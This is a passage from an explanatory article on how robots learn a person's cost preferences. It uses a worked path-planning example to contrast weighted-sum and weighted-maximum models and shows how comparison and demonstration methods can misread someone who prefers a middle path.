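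Kalavadia and colleagues also prove that if a person's true cost is a weighted maximum of n features and the robot uses the same weights in a sum, the true cost of the robot's path is at most n times that of her best path. In the vase example, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7. If Y had costs of (0.51, 0.51), the ratio would be 1.96, close to the limit of 2 for two features. Changing the weights in the sum would not help, because the robot could still choose only X or Z.

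The robot could also randomise, taking X on half its trips and Z on the other half. Its average costs would then be (0.5, 0.5), both lower than Y's. This is an improvement for a cost such as electricity, where only the monthly total matters. But on every trip, the robot still either passes 10 cm from the vase or takes 20 seconds longer, so Ana never gets the path she wanted. The average is better only if every centimetre is equally valuable, which Ana rejects.

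A similar question arises when a robot learns a policy instead of planning a single path. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that the shape of the set of achievable returns and the way the designer combines the objectives determine whether weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that policies learned for all possible weights cover the whole Pareto front if it is convex. For a non-convex front, its proof relies on specially designed teacher preferences.

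### What a robot learns from someone who wants the middle path

Suppose Ana prefers Y to both X and Z, and the robot assumes her reward is a weighted sum. Her first answer implies a weight on time of at most 0.4, and her second implies at least 0.6. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 10, the best-fitting weight is 0.5, which gives each of her answers a probability of 27%. With this weight, X and Z tie for first and Y comes last, so the robot will take one of the two paths she rejected. If the robot also estimates β, it will conclude that she answers at random.

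Demonstrations can mislead the robot even more. If Ana always demonstrates Y, her average costs are (0.6, 0.6), but a robot that considers all three paths equally likely expects (0.53, 0.53). The maximum-entropy update therefore lowers both cost weights below zero, which would mean that Ana likes delays and near misses. If the designer forbids negative weights, both stay at zero, and the robot concludes that she doesn't care about either feature.

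These failures are visible, but the problem may also go undetected. Botros and colleagues report that some methods prepare the robot's questions by planning the best path for each of many sets of weights. Path Y would then never appear in a question. Ana would choose between X and Z, her answers would fit a weighted sum perfectly, and the robot would become confident in weights that can't produce the path she likes best. The designer can avoid this by including some paths from a planner that searches the whole front.

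If Ana chooses Y, the robot still has to work out why. She may have a limit of 30 cm, care only about the larger of two weighted costs, or value each extra centimetre less than the one before. Offering her a choice between Y and the path that takes no extra time and passes 29 cm from the vase would help distinguish these explanations. She would still choose Y if she had a strict limit or used the weighted maximum, but she would switch if her costs grew with the square of each score, because the new path would cost 0.38 and Y would cost 0.72.

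Wilde and colleagues left it to future work to learn a user's weights for a maximum. Outside robotics, Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023) learn such weights in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*. They use comparisons and "improvement requests", in which the person names the objective that most needs to improve. With a maximum, the answer depends on the option the person is looking at, whereas with a linear reward it would always be the feature with the largest weight, apart from mistakes. If Ana looks at a path with costs of 0.4 for time and 0.5 for closeness and asks for less delay, her weight on time must be at least 1.25 times her weight on closeness.

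Ozaki and colleagues tested their method on standard optimisation problems and on choosing settings for machine-learning models, where it outperformed the methods they compared it with. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the same kind of utility to find how much accuracy a decision-maker will give up for privacy.

Robotics researchers seem not to have followed yet. The weights in Kalavadia and colleagues' planner come from an outside decision-maker, and *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* still assumes a linear reward. One obstacle is that learning the weights becomes more complicated. With a sum, every answer makes a flat cut through the space of weights, but with a maximum and three or more costs, an answer can leave a region with dents. If Ana accepts a slower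 path that is better for both her laptop and herself, either concern could have decided her choice.
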